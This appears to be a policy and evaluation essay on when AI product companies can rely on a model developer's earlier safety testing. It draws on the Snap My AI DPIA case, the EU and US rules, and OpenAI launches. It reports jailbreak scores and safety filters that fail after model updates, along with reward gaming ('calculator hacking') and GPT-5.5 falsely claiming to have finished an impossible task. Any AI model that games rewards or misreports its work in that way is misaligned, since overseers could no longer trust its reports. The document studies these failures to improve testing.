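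The ICO noted some inconsistency in Snap's account and remarked that such an important error had appeared four times, but it accepted the explanation and finally decided that Snap had not broken the consultation rule. The ICO may well be right about what Snap's staff believed in February 2023. The error is still hardly reassuring about the review, since anyone who read the table before launch should have questioned that line. In *ICO's Snap My AI decision has lessons for everyone undertaking DPIAs*, the privacy lawyer Boardman suggests an automatic check that flags any assessment with a high remaining risk. Someone would then at least have to decide whether the entry was a mistake or the product should not launch.

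Snap sent the ICO a fifth DPIA on 22 November 2023. It described step by step what Snap, OpenAI and Microsoft did with the data for each kind of message. It gave user numbers, retention periods and reasons for each risk rating, and listed the other protective measures Snap had considered and rejected. It assessed seven general risks, including harmful or misleading answers and the possibility that teenagers would rely on My AI for emotional support and become isolated. It then went through the 15 principles of the ICO's code on designing online services for children.

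The fifth DPIA listed specific measures for teenagers. Snap estimates each user's age, compares the estimate with the age the user gave, and tells the model to respond suitably for the lower of the two. It rewrote the opening notice so that younger users could understand it, and it let parents see whether their child was using the chatbot. Snap later let parents turn the chatbot off. It rated the risk that My AI would show teenagers unsuitable content as high before these and other measures, and medium after them.

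Snap also compared generative AI with its older technology more fully. It concluded that people would, if anything, be more "tentative" about what they told My AI than about what they typed into ordinary search services. This is hard to reconcile with other parts of the same document, where Snap recognised that teenagers might overshare and that a product meant to be an "AI best friend" might lead users to disclose sensitive data. The ICO found only that Snap had now considered the question and documented its answer, and did not decide whether the conclusion was reasonable.

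### Why there was no enforcement

On 21 May 2024 the ICO decided that Snap's fifth DPIA met the legal requirements as of 22 November 2023. Because Snap had now produced the compliant assessment that the proposed notice would have required, the ICO had no grounds to issue the notice. It made no final finding on whether the earlier versions had broken the law, and no finding on whether My AI complied with the rest of data protection law.

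Boardman points out that this reasoning applies to an enforcement notice, which corrects future conduct, but not to fines or reprimands for past conduct. The ICO announced neither when it closed the case. In its closing statement, *We warn organisations must not ignore data protection risks* (2024), the ICO called the investigation a "warning shot for industry" and told companies to assess such risks before bringing products to market.

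The ICO's warning to Snap was fairly gentle. Snap ran My AI for nearly nine months before completing an assessment that the ICO accepted, and it had to change its paperwork and some features but never had to withdraw the product. A company that cared only about speed might accept those terms. But the ICO now has a clear precedent for saying that a product company can't leave risk assessment to its model supplier, and the next company will find it harder to claim it didn't know how much detail the ICO expects.

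A DPIA is also a limited kind of safety evaluation. In the ICO's view, it must cover any harm to people's rights and freedoms, not just leaks of personal data. Snap's fifth version included loneliness and harmful answers. But the law does not specify how many conversations to test or what failure rate is acceptable. In its published decision, the ICO evaluates the quality of Snap's reasoning but gives no results from testing My AI, such as how it answered a thousand messages from an imaginary fourteen-year-old. Boardman herself describes part of the revision as "padding out the analysis". A well-written DPIA can show that a company knew what to test for, but not that the product passed.

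### The complaints in the United States

The United States has no general federal equivalent of the DPIA for consumer apps, so regulators there have mostly relied on consumer protection law. In January 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main federal consumer protection agency, referred a complaint about Snap's My AI to the Department of Justice. *Statement of the Federal Trade Commission* (2025) says the agency had "reason to believe" Snap was violating or about to violate the law, and that the complaint concerned alleged risks and harms to young users. The investigation began with a check on whether Snap was complying with a 2014 settlement.

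Outsiders can't judge the strength of the complaint, because the FTC never published it. Ferguson (2025), one of the commissioners, opposed it in *Statement of Commissioner Andrew N. Ferguson*, arguing that it misread the FTC Act and conflicted with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. He had not taken part in the meeting where the FTC approved it. According to GZERO Media, Snap told reporters that the complaint was "based on inaccuracies and lacks concrete evidence", and criticised the FTC for announcing it at the very end of the Biden administration.

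Snap's *2025 Annual Report* states that the Justice Department did not act on the referral within the legal time limit, so the complaint returned to the FTC, which had taken no further action on it. This is Snap's own account, but a listed company has strong legal reasons to make its annual report accurate. No court has ruled on whether Snap did anything wrong, so the episode is weak evidence about how much testing federal law requires.

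In September 2025 the FTC ordered seven companies, including Snap and OpenAI, to explain how they test for and monitor negative effects of their chatbots before and after launch. The orders sought information and don't imply that any company broke the law.

States have gone further than the federal government. Utah sued Snap on 30 June 2025 over several Snapchat features, including its chatbot, My AI. The state alleges that senior engineering managers at Snap called the launch "reckless" because testing was insufficient, and that employees warned the chatbot could be tricked into saying almost anything, according to a state press release reprinted in Utah Policy's *Majority of Utah's Snapchat lawsuit unredacted*. Snap asked a federal court to block Utah from using its consumer protection laws in this way, but a judge dismissed that challenge in March 2026, according to Bloomberg Government's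 *Utah Wins Dismissal of Snapchat Suit Over Age-Check Enforcement* (2026). The ruling left Utah's case to the state court and did not decide the dispute over My AI.

West Virginia filed a similar suit on 5 November 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *West Virginia Sues Snap Over Snapchat and Its My AI Chatbot* (2026), the state alleges that Snap released the chatbot to minors after only a short period of testing, and that the subscriber launch exposed thousands of teenagers to it. The complaint cites tests reported by *The Washington Post* in which My AI told a user who claimed to be 15 how to hide the smell of alcohol and marijuana. These claims are unproven. If the states can prove them, OpenAI's testing of the underlying model will not help Snap much, because the states allege that Snap did not test its own chatbot enough with the teenagers it knew would use it.

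### The EU AI Act

The AI Act distinguishes between the provider of a general-purpose model and the provider of a system built on it. The system provider is the company that develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market under its own name. For a product like My AI, OpenAI would be the model provider and Snap the system provider. A model developer that launches its own app is both.

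Since 2 August 2025, Article 53 has required model providers to give documentation to companies that plan to build on their models, although it exempts many open-source models. Providers of models on the market before that date have until August 2027. The documentation must help the product company understand what the model can and can't do, and comply with its own duties. Annex XII sets out the minimum contents, which include the model's intended tasks, the uses the developer forbids, the input and output types, integration instructions, and information about the training data.

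That list does not include safety test results. Developers of models with systemic risk must record their evaluation results for the authorities, but the Act gives product companies no general right to see them. A company that wants to rely on earlier tests should therefore require in its contract that the developer share the results, the model version tested and the settings used. Otherwise, the documentation it receives may meet the legal minimum without showing whether anyone has tested the model with children.

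A product company can become the provider of a model if it alters that model enough. In guidelines published in July 2025, the European Commission suggested a threshold: further training that uses more than one third of the computing power used to train the original. If the developer used 3 × 10^25 operations, for example, the product company would need to use more than 10^25 in further training. Fine-tuning on a few thousand customer conversations would use far less, and adding instructions, memory or a search tool involves no training. So most product companies will not take on the model provider's duties, even if their changes make the chatbot behave very differently.

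System providers have their own duties under the Act, but for an ordinary chatbot these don't include a prescribed safety test. Since August 2026 they have had to design such systems so that people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Since February 2025 the Act has also banned systems that exploit people's vulnerabilities, including those due to age, to distort their behaviour in ways likely to cause significant harm. A company making an AI companion for teenagers therefore needs to find out whether its product does this. Testing is the obvious way, but the Act leaves the method to the company.

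The Act is much stricter about uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants or marking exams. Providers of these systems must test them before putting them on the market, though the duties do not apply yet. A company that gives a general chatbot one of these purposes becomes the provider of a high-risk system, even if it does not change the model's weights. Ordinary companion and chat apps are not classed as high-risk.

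### Companion chatbots, product safety and liability

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers chatbots that give human-like responses and can meet a user's social needs over repeated conversations. It excludes some bots, such as those that only provide customer service. The duties apply to the operator, the company that makes the chatbot available to people in California, even if another company trained the model.

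An operator must tell users that the chatbot is AI if a reasonable person might think it was human. It must also have a protocol to prevent the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, and publish the details on its website. The protocol must include referring users at risk to a crisis service. If the operator knows that a user is a minor, it must by default remind them at least every three hours that they are not talking to a person and should take a break. It must also take reasonable steps to prevent certain sexual content. From July 2027, operators will report each year on their crisis referrals to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

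SB 243 comes closest to covering the AI companion for teenagers that fell outside the rules for frontier models. It doesn't require the operator to test the protocol before launch, though it is hard to see how a company could responsibly publish one without trying it on the finished product. As enacted, the law doesn't name eating disorders, so it may give the operator no clear duty to check what the companion tells a girl who says she has stopped eating.

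The EU's General Product Safety Regulation is broader. Since 13 December 2024, it has required manufacturers to analyse a consumer product's risks and prepare technical documentation before putting it on the market. They must consider who will use the product, including children, and any functions that learn or change. In principle, the analysis should include an eating disorder if the manufacturer can foresee the risk. However, the regulation defines a product as an "item" and does not expressly mention software, so it applies more clearly to a talking toy than to an app. It also covers only risks that more specific EU safety rules do not already cover.

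The new Product Liability Directive removes that doubt for compensation claims, because it expressly treats software as a product. EU countries must bring it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it will apply to products marketed after that date. An injured person will have to prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. Damage includes medically recognised harm to mental health. The maker of the finished product can be liable, and so can the maker of a defective component, which could be the model.

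The directive does not require any test before launch, but it makes skipping one riskier. A court deciding whether a product was defective will consider how people could reasonably be expected to use it and the needs of the group it was meant for. A model developer's good results with adult programmers would therefore be a weak answer to a claim about a product for children. A company can defend itself by showing that the scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, but not merely by showing that it never looked. If the company refuses a court's order to disclose relevant evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective, though the company can try to rebut this.

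| Rule | Who is bound | Is testing before launch required? | Must anything be public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK and EU data protection law (DPIA) | Controller, usually the product company | A written risk assessment if the risk is likely to be high, but no set tests | No duty to publish the DPIA |
| US consumer protection law | Company offering the product | No general test, but poor testing may support a claim | No general duty, but safety claims must not mislead |
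| EU AI Act, model rules (since August 2025) | Model provider | Yes, for models with systemic risk | A summary of the training content |
| EU AI Act, system rules (in stages since February 2025) | System provider, usually the product company | Not for ordinary chatbots; high-risk systems will need it | Users must know that they are dealing with AI |
| California SB 243 (since January 2026) | Operator of a companion chatbot | No set tests, but a crisis protocol must be in place | The crisis protocol |
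| EU General Product Safety Regulation (since December 2024) | Manufacturer | A risk analysis, where the regulation applies | A way for consumers to complain, and warnings about dangerous products |
| EU Product Liability Directive (products marketed after 9 December 2026) | Makers of the product and its components | No, but a defect can lead to liability | No, but courts can order disclosure to a claimant |

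## Whether the reasons for relying on earlier testing hold

In April 2025 OpenAI released GPT-4.1, a model designed for writing code and following instructions closely, to its API customers. It published no system card. A month later it added the model to ChatGPT, making it available to subscribers who had never used the API. OpenAI still published no card, but it gave reasons for thinking the launch was safe.

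Companies and their defenders give six main reasons for relying on earlier testing. They say that people can already use the model, that it has caused no serious incident, that it is the same model the developer tested, that it is less capable than others already released, that the existing safeguards carry over, and that a company learns more from a limited release than from further laboratory tests. Any of these can be a good reason, but each depends on facts about the new product and on which harm the company has in mind.

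### OpenAI's case for GPT-4.1

Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of safety systems, made the company's case in posts on X. McKay's *OpenAI Brings GPT-4.1 to ChatGPT* quotes him as saying that GPT-4.1 built on the safety work and mitigations for GPT-4o, an older model in ChatGPT, and performed "at parity" with it on OpenAI's standard safety evaluations. Heidecke added that GPT-4.1 "doesn't introduce new modalities or ways of interacting with the model" and was no more intelligent than o3, another OpenAI model. A modality is a kind of input or output, such as speech or images. By comparing GPT-4.1 with o3, Heidecke came close to saying that it was not a frontier model. This matters because the Preparedness Framework covers every frontier model that OpenAI plans to release.

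OpenAI opened a public Safety Evaluations Hub at about the same time, and some scores for GPT-4.1 came out. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4.1 and 4.1 mini to ChatGPT* reports that the model scored 0.96 on jailbreaks (prompts written to get round a model's refusals) that came from people, but only 0.23 on StrongReject, an academic jailbreak test, where GPT-4o mini and o3 did better. Heidecke claimed parity only with GPT-4o, so the low score doesn't refute him. But it does show that a claim of parity means little without the numbers, because two models can be equally easy to jailbreak.

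Part of the criticism of OpenAI that spring was about candour. When the company revised the Preparedness Framework in April, it dropped a commitment to test fine-tuned models. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that people could reasonably disagree about whether such tests were necessary, and that removing a commitment was better than ignoring it. But he wanted OpenAI to be clearer that it had dropped this one, according to CyberScoop. His point also applies to GPT-4.1. OpenAI may have been right that the model needed no more testing, but outsiders had to piece together its argument from posts and scores.

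### The model is already available

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers defended the ChatGPT launch partly on the ground that its model was already available, which is probably the most common of the six reasons. This argument relies on marginal risk, the risk a launch adds beyond what people can already do with existing tools. If a criminal can already get a model's help with malware, adding the same model to a chat app gives him very little extra help.

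This argument was strong in the case of GPT-4.1. GitHub (2025) began making it the default model in Copilot, its code-suggestion tool, on 8 May. OpenAI announced the ChatGPT version on 14 May, going by the dates in eWeek's *OpenAI Launches GPT-4.1 in ChatGPT, Responding to Strong User Demand* (2025). Anyone who wanted to misuse the model's coding skills already had at least two ways to do it, so keeping the model out of ChatGPT would have delayed them by only a few minutes.

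The argument holds only if the people who might misuse the model already have practical access to it, which they don't if the developer sells only to customers it has vetted. The new product also must not make the harm easier, for example by adding tools the API version lacked. And the existing risk must be acceptable. If nobody tested the API version properly, the developer can't use that release as evidence that the new product is acceptable.

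OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) describes an attempt to measure marginal risk directly. The company tested the biochemistry knowledge of GPT-5.5 and its predecessor, GPT-5.4 Thinking, to estimate the "incremental risk over generally accessible models". It decided beforehand that a rise of 30 percentage points would call for further investigation. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 30.97% and GPT-5.5 scored 32.32%, a rise of 1.35 points. GPT-5.5 Pro, which uses more computing power per answer, scored 39.26%, or 8.29 points more than GPT-5.4 Thinking.

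Setting the limit in advance is good practice, but comparing each model only with the last one lets small gains accumulate. Four successive releases could each gain 8.29 points, about 33 in total, without any of them reaching the limit. Each release would also become part of what is "generally accessible" when the next one came up for review. OpenAI partly avoids this problem because it also uses fixed standards, such as the scores of human experts. A company that relies on marginal risk should do the same, or keep comparing new models with the last one it assessed fully.

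For everyday harm, prior availability is a much weaker argument because most consumers were not using the model. A fourteen-year-old with no API account was not exposed to it when programmers could buy access a month earlier. The new model should be compared with the one she would otherwise use. OpenAI replaced GPT-4o mini with GPT-4.1 mini for all ChatGPT users, including free users, so the sensible comparison for them was between those two models. Heidecke's claim of parity with GPT-4o was at least the right kind of argument, since it compared the new model with one that ChatGPT users already had. But it could reassure parents only if OpenAI's standard evaluations included the conversations that children have.

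### It has been used without serious incident

No developer seems to have published this reason explicitly, though Taylor and Summers came close when they pointed out that GPT-3.5 had been available for more than eight months. At its best, the argument is sensible, because real customers send millions of messages that no tester would think of, and some customers would probably have noticed a common and serious fault in the model.

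Research at OpenAI gives some support to relying on earlier testing. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues tried to forecast how often new models would misbehave in ChatGPT. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply, had the new model write a replacement, and graded the result. The study used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers compared their forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour with a simple guess that each would stay as common as it had been under the previous model. The forecasts were more accurate than this guess for 11 of the 20 kinds, but no better on average by the measure the researchers had chosen in advance.

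A track record can predict a good deal when the product and its users stay roughly the same. It does worse when behaviour changes. Among the 11 kinds of misbehaviour whose frequency rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was closer than the track record for eight. The study also left out API and business traffic, so it provides no evidence that a clean record among API customers predicts behaviour in a consumer app.

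Relying on earlier testing can go wrong even when the model and its failure rate for each group of users stay the same. Suppose a model gives a seriously harmful answer in 0.01% of conversations with ordinary users and 1% of conversations with vulnerable ones, such as people in a mental health crisis. A business product that uses the model has a million conversations, 1% of them with vulnerable people. The consumer version has 50 million, 10% of them with vulnerable people.

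| Invented figures | Business product | Consumer product |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | 1 million | 50 million |
| Share with vulnerable users | 1% | 10% |
| Expected failures, ordinary users | 99 | 4,500 |
| Expected failures, vulnerable users | 100 | 50,000 |
| Total expected failures | 199 | 54,500 |
| Failures per 10,000 conversations | About 2 | About 11 |

The total number of failures grows about 274-fold, although the number of conversations grows only 50-fold. The rest of the increase comes from the change in users. If the vulnerable share had stayed at 1%, the consumer product would have had 9,950 failures.

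The business product's record would also understate how often it failed. If one failure in a hundred led to a complaint, the company would have received two complaints in a million conversations, and a busy support team might not have connected them. "No serious incident" often means only that nobody reported one, and people in distress may be among the least likely to write to customer support.

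The reason holds only if the earlier users resemble the new ones, the product works in much the same way, and someone was looking for the harm in question. A company that knows the failure rate for each group can recalculate the total for its expected audience, as in the table. Few companies will know these rates, because API customers may not tell the developer who their users are.

Another reason a track record is weak evidence about catastrophic misuse is that very few people want to make a biological weapon, and those who do will try to hide it. Eight months without a known incident may mean that the model can't help them, that the safeguards work, or that nobody capable has tried.

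### It is the same model

The most natural reason for relying on earlier testing is that the model hasn't changed, and this can be a very good reason. If the weights are identical, the new product's model can't contain more knowledge of chemistry than the old one's, and a thorough capability test will already have covered a more capable system than a plain chat app.

A company first has to establish that the model is the same one that was tested, which outsiders usually can't do. *The Model You Evaluated Is Not the Model Being Served*, a 2026 audit, covers the public documents of 13 providers, seven that develop models and six that host them for others. None gave enough information to connect a published safety evaluation to the system that customers use. To make that connection, the researchers looked for a named version in the evaluation, a matching version label in the API, and a clear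 account of when a change in behaviour leads to new tests or limits the old claims.

The audit also includes four small experiments. In one, DeepSeek V3 behaved differently depending on which service supplied it, and in another, a single deployment behaved differently across languages. The researchers could not tell what caused the differences because they could not match the model they were using to a particular tested version. The experiments can't show how common such differences are, but they are a good reason not to treat a shared name as proof that a model is the version that was tested.

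Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, reached much the same result with a different sample of nine developers and seven hosts. Seven of the nine developers published numerical safety results, but they didn't fully link those results to the specific versions they released. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, for example, names the tested models as gpt-5-thinking and gpt-5-main, while the API offers dated versions such as gpt-5-2025-08-07, and the card doesn't specify which of these produced the results. Anthropic came closest to making the link. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 identifies the final released version as the one tested, although some of the dangerous-capability results are the highest scores from several internal versions.

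The gap is widest at the step from API to consumer product. Seven of the developers ran both an API and a chatbot, and none of the seven disclosed which dated version of the model the chatbot was using at a given time. A reader who knows that a company tested its API model therefore can't check whether the public chatbot uses the same one. One person did the scoring from public documents, and a co-author then checked the evidence. The study doesn't establish that the two versions usually differ.

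Earlier testing may not apply if a product company chooses its model by a general name, because the developer can change the model behind that name. According to Abraham and Bucknall, DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-chat through ten documented releases over 19 months. A company that tested its app in the first month and never changed its code could have been running a very different model by the last. Using a dated version, where the developer offers one, avoids most of this problem, but the filters or hidden instructions around the model may still change. Most companies have chosen not to offer a way to check for changes, but one host, Replicate, identifies each version by a code computed from its contents, so a customer can confirm that nothing has changed.

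Even identical weights can behave differently in different surroundings. *The name is not the model* compares two routes to a model with the same name. About one refusal in ten on one route, and none on the other, cited a numbered "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that did not appear in the recorded instructions. The model may have invented the rule, or a hidden layer of software may have supplied it, and a customer can't tell which.

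The OpenAI study of replayed conversations has stronger evidence on this point, because the researchers knew which model they were running. Their worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", a way of gaming the training reward that first appeared in GPT-5.1. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real figure was 35.2. To find the causes of such errors, they also had GPT-5.4 replay its own conversations. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test environment and the live product, such as tools that worked slightly differently. If the two environments had matched perfectly, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. OpenAI missed most cases of calculator hacking even though it was trying to copy its own product, so a product company that relies on tests of the bare API model should expect to do no better.

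### The dispute over GPT-5.4 Pro

OpenAI released GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.4 Pro on 5 March 2026, but its *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) covers only Thinking. Pro cost much more and did better on difficult tasks. In *The current SOTA model was released without safety evals* (2026), Mahajan and a co-author objected that Pro had no public safety results, even though it was probably the best system in the world for biological research and some other risky work.

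They had found the issue by accident, when Mahajan ran a biology test on GPT-5.2 Pro instead of GPT-5.2 Thinking, at a cost of $6,000, and noticed that it did unusually well. They could not find OpenAI's own safety results for GPT-5.2 Pro. They thought it highly unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro posed a catastrophic risk, largely because OpenAI's filters applied to it too. But they complained that outsiders could not track what the most capable system could do.

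Commenters pointed out that Pro is probably not a separate model, but seems to run the same model several times on each question and select the best answer. One suggested that OpenAI would consider any such arrangement safe if the underlying model was safe, because its tests should already allow for people who build powerful software around the model. Outsiders could approximate Pro fairly closely by asking the ordinary version many times and having a model choose among the answers. Others had noticed the issue before. OpenAI had referred readers of its o3-pro launch to the system card for o3, since the two used the same model. For GPT-5, it had called the results for the Thinking version "strong proxies" for Pro and had not repeated most of the tests.

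Mahajan and the co-author corrected their post and said they should have looked into this sooner, but they kept their recommendations. They argued that OpenAI evidently thought the difference mattered, since it charged far more for Pro and listed it separately in the API. A commenter recalled that Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, had said of o3-pro that the term "system card" exists because "the model isn't the only thing that matters". Brundage also said that if OpenAI had decided a full assessment was not worth the time, it should just say so. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, wanted o3-pro's results on the charts, since they were presumably different.

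The critics were right that Pro's results could differ from the ordinary version's, though wrong to call it an untested model. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.5, published seven weeks later, reports such a difference. The company still treated the ordinary version's results as strong proxies for GPT-5.5 Pro's, but tested Pro separately where it thought the extra computing power could change the risk or the safeguards required. On a test of the practical knowledge that scientists pick up in the laboratory, GPT-5.5 scored below the experts' 80%, while Pro scored 81.67%.

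A gap of less than two points above the line might be chance, and it made no practical difference because OpenAI was already treating both versions as High in biology and applying the matching safeguards. The same point is probably the best defence of what it did with GPT-5.4 Pro. Once a model has the safeguards for High, a somewhat better score matters only if it might reach Critical. But if GPT-5.5 had been just below High, OpenAI could have drawn the wrong conclusion from the ordinary version alone. It seems to have understood this, because it tested GPT-5's Pro setting on biology when the ordinary version was close to the threshold.

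"The same model" is therefore a good reason to reuse a capability test if the developer knows the version is the same, if the product adds no tools or computing power beyond those in the test, and if the earlier result was not close to a limit. It is a poor reason to reuse a test of everyday behaviour, because a product company can add a lot around the model, as Snap did with My AI.

### It is less capable than other models

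Heidecke's remark that GPT-4.1 did not surpass o3 suggests one reason for relying on earlier testing. If OpenAI had assessed a stronger model and found it safe enough to release, a weaker one should be at least as safe. A person planning an attack will use the best model available, so releasing a weaker one would not help them.

Comparing models by overall capability has a weakness, because one model can be better than another at some things and worse at others. OpenAI advertised that GPT-4.1 was better than GPT-4o in some areas, and its paid graders preferred websites built by GPT-4.1 80% of the time. The new model could also take in up to a million tokens (short pieces of text), according to McKay. Tests made up of short prompts would not cover inputs that long, even if long inputs are not a new way of interacting. A company relying on the comparison needs to show that the new model is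 weaker at whatever could cause the harm. The EU Code's "similarly safe or safer" rule takes this approach by requiring a separate comparison for each systemic risk.

The stronger model must also have been safe enough for the same users. If OpenAI allowed only vetted security firms to use a powerful model, that would not show that a slightly weaker one is safe for everyone.

None of this helps much with everyday harm, because a less capable model is not necessarily better behaved and may well be worse. A model that knows less medicine can give more dangerous medical advice, and it may be just as fluent. Capability does not predict honesty either. Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested GPT-5.5 for OpenAI, gave it an impossible programming task. GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished it in 29% of attempts, compared with 7% for the weaker GPT-5.4 and 10% for GPT-5.3 Codex. The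 order could be reversed in another test, so a company has to measure the behaviour itself.

### Existing safeguards carry over

OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) describes the model's safeguards as "largely the same" as those for GPT-5.2 Instant. The card for GPT-5.4 Thinking has similar wording, but adds that the model was the first general-purpose one in the series with safeguards for High capability in cybersecurity. Reusing safeguards is usually sensible, because engineers have had time to fix faults in the existing ones, and a new filter written for each launch would probably be worse.

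The safeguard must be present in the new product, though, and it may not come with the model. Abraham and Bucknall note that Microsoft's cloud service applies content filters by default to OpenAI's models, while OpenAI's own API does not have the same filters. A company that tested its chatbot through Microsoft and then moved to OpenAI would lose those filters even if it kept the same model. OpenAI's published estimate of how often GPT-5.5 would break its content rules in ChatGPT left out the other safeguards around the model, so OpenAI expected the real rates to be lower. A business that builds its own app can't expect the same reduction unless the app has equivalent safeguards.

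A safeguard may also stop working when the model changes. Some filters classify text using embeddings, the lists of numbers that a model uses to represent the text. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues, in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, shifted these numbers slightly, by an angle of about one degree, to imitate the effect of a model update. The filter's score for telling harmful from harmless text fell from 85% to 50%, which is no better than guessing. Its average confidence fell by only 14%, and it made 72% of its mistakes with high confidence, so a company that monitored confidence might not have noticed the failure. These shifts were artificial, and a real update could do less damage or more. The result is also little evidence about filters that use a separate model to read the finished text. But a company that fine-tunes a model should find out which kind of filter it has.

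Trained refusals raise a similar problem. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* proves that black-box tests, which examine only a model's visible answers, can't guarantee that it will stay safe after an update. Two models could give the same answers today but respond very differently to the same further training. The proof shows that this is possible, not that most fine-tuning makes a safe model dangerous. Still, good results from before fine-tuning can't replace tests afterwards.

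Product companies often rely on their own instructions as a safeguard, such as telling a chatbot never to discuss certain topics with children. OpenAI trains its models to put these system instructions above the user's, but VentureBeat reports that GPT-4.1 scored 0.71 on a test of conflicts between the two. If that is a pass rate, the model failed nearly three times in ten. The test was probably harder than ordinary use, but such an instruction would still have been unreliable as a company's main protection for teenagers.

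OpenAI checks that its most important safeguards still work when it reuses them. When it reused its biological safeguards for GPT-5.5, it had experts try to get round them again and invited outside researchers to look for a single jailbreak that would defeat them all. Safeguards against everyday harm should be retested too. If a crisis message for users who mention self-harm worked in the old product, the company still needs to check that it appears in the new one, including when a user speaks instead of typing.

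### A limited release teaches more than laboratory tests

OpenAI has used this argument since at least the release of ChatGPT, which it called a step in "iterative deployment". Mira Murati's example was GPT-3. Its most common abuse turned out to be spam, which more testing for political disinformation would not have revealed.

The study by Williams and colleagues gives the argument more support than anything OpenAI had in 2022. The researchers compared their replayed conversations with one of OpenAI's standard tests, a set of difficult prompts that had caused trouble before. They looked at 13 cases in which some kind of forbidden content had become clearly more or less common after a release. The standard test correctly predicted the direction of the change in seven of them, about as many as guessing would, while the replayed conversations did so in 12. The difficult prompts are still useful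 for finding out what happens in rare and dangerous situations, but they were a poor guide to how often ordinary users would have problems.

But this evidence also weakens the case for launching a product to learn from the public. The method needs conversations with the previous model, not the new one, so a developer that already runs a chatbot could use it before a launch, although the researchers tested it largely in hindsight, on models that were already out. Public collections of conversations gave worse but still useful forecasts, so even a company with no chatbot of its own could start with those. The argument for a limited release is strongest when a product is so new that no similar conversations exist.

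The release also has to be limited. ChatGPT was called a "research preview", but its release wasn't limited in practice. Snap started with a smaller group, but a large share of them were teenagers, the people it most needed to protect. OpenAI collected feedback on GPT-5.5 from nearly 200 early-access partners before release, which is closer to what the argument requires. But partners who volunteer to try a new model are unlikely to include many lonely fifteen-year-olds, so the company would have to learn about them another way, probably without recruiting them for an experiment.

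A limited release is a test only if someone watches the results and can stop it. Before it begins, the company should decide which harms to look for, who will read the conversations, and how many failures would make it withdraw the product. A release to a small group reveals only common problems. The OpenAI study aimed to detect new kinds of misbehaviour that occurred in at least about 0.003% of replies. Misbehaviour just below that rate could still occur nearly 1,500 times in 50 million replies.

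A public release makes little sense as a way to learn about catastrophic misuse, because a company can't let people try to build weapons and see how many succeed. It can learn useful things about how attackers try to get round its filters, but it needs good evidence that the filters work before the release.

### Catastrophic misuse and everyday harm

The reasons for relying on earlier testing hold better for some harms than for others because the harms arise in different ways. Catastrophic misuse depends on what a small number of determined people can do with the best tools they can get, so making a model easier for the public to use may not affect it at all. Everyday harm depends on who uses the product, how many people use it, and how it responds to them in conversation, and a consumer launch changes all of these.

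| Reason | Catastrophic misuse | Everyday harm to consumers |
|---|---|---|
| Already available | Good, if attackers had practical access to the same capability | Weak, because most consumers were not using the model |
| No serious incident | Weak, because attempts are rare and hidden | Useful only if the users and the product are similar |
| Same model | Good for capability tests, if the version is confirmed and the product adds no new tools | Weak, because instructions, memory and users affect the result |
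| Less capable | Good, if it is weaker at the dangerous task | Very weak, and sometimes backwards |
| Safeguards carry over | Good, after a check that they are present and still work | Partial, because they may not cover the new users' problems |
| Limited release teaches more | Poor | Good, if the release is small, monitored and easy to reverse |

Several weak reasons for relying on earlier testing don't combine into a strong one, because they often rest on the same evidence. Suppose a company building an AI companion for teenagers argues that the model has been tested, that eight months of business use went well, and that the filters are unchanged. If the tests and the business use involved only adults, the company can learn little about teenagers from any of the three.

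For the risk of catastrophic misuse, the reasons for relying on GPT-4.1's earlier testing were mostly good enough. Programmers could already use the model, OpenAI had judged it no more intelligent than o3, and ChatGPT gave it no new way to act in the world. OpenAI could have made a much more convincing case by publishing comparisons on specific dangers, such as help with biological weapons, instead of a general claim about intelligence.

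OpenAI's case on everyday harm was less complete. The best part was the comparison with GPT-4o, because that model was already in ChatGPT and GPT-4.1 would have many of the same users. Free users received GPT-4.1 mini in place of GPT-4o mini, and a full set of results for GPT-4.1 mini would have been more useful to the public than the statement that GPT-4.1 was no more intelligent than o3. Those results should have come from tests inside ChatGPT, with its instructions and filters switched on, and should have covered long conversations as well as single questions.

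## Testing the product before launch

Suppose an education company wants to launch a study helper for 13 to 17-year-olds. The helper will use a released model through the API, without further training. Students can type questions, photograph their homework and ask the helper to search the web. The company instructs the helper to act as a patient tutor who explains a problem before giving the answer. The helper remembers earlier sessions so it can return to topics a student found hard. The model's developer has published a system card, and the company wants to reuse as much of it as it honestly can.

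It could work in this order:

1. Record the exact model version and the earlier tests it relies on.
2. List every difference between the conditions of those tests and the conditions of the product.
3. Name the harm each difference could cause.
4. Mark which earlier results still apply.
5. Set a pass mark for each remaining test, and decide who can stop the launch.
6. Run those tests on the finished product.

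Companies will be tempted to leave the fifth step until they have results, when a disappointing figure can start to look acceptable.

### Recording what the developer tested

The company can't identify the model by its name alone. On 6 August 2026 OpenAI put new versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna into ChatGPT, while its coding tool Codex kept the July versions under the same names. *GPT-5.6 — August Updates* (OpenAI, 2026) distinguishes the versions by month of release. Their successors change quickly too, and the list of system cards on OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page includes two updates for GPT-6 Luna in October 2026 alone.

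The test results also depend on the model's settings. OpenAI ran its everyday safety tests on the August models at their lowest reasoning effort, because most people use them that way, and its dangerous-capability tests at the highest. If the study helper uses a middle setting, the dangerous-capability results should still hold, but the everyday safety results are less certain to. OpenAI also tested for forbidden content without the filters and other safeguards used in ChatGPT, so those results don't show how ChatGPT or the study helper would behave.

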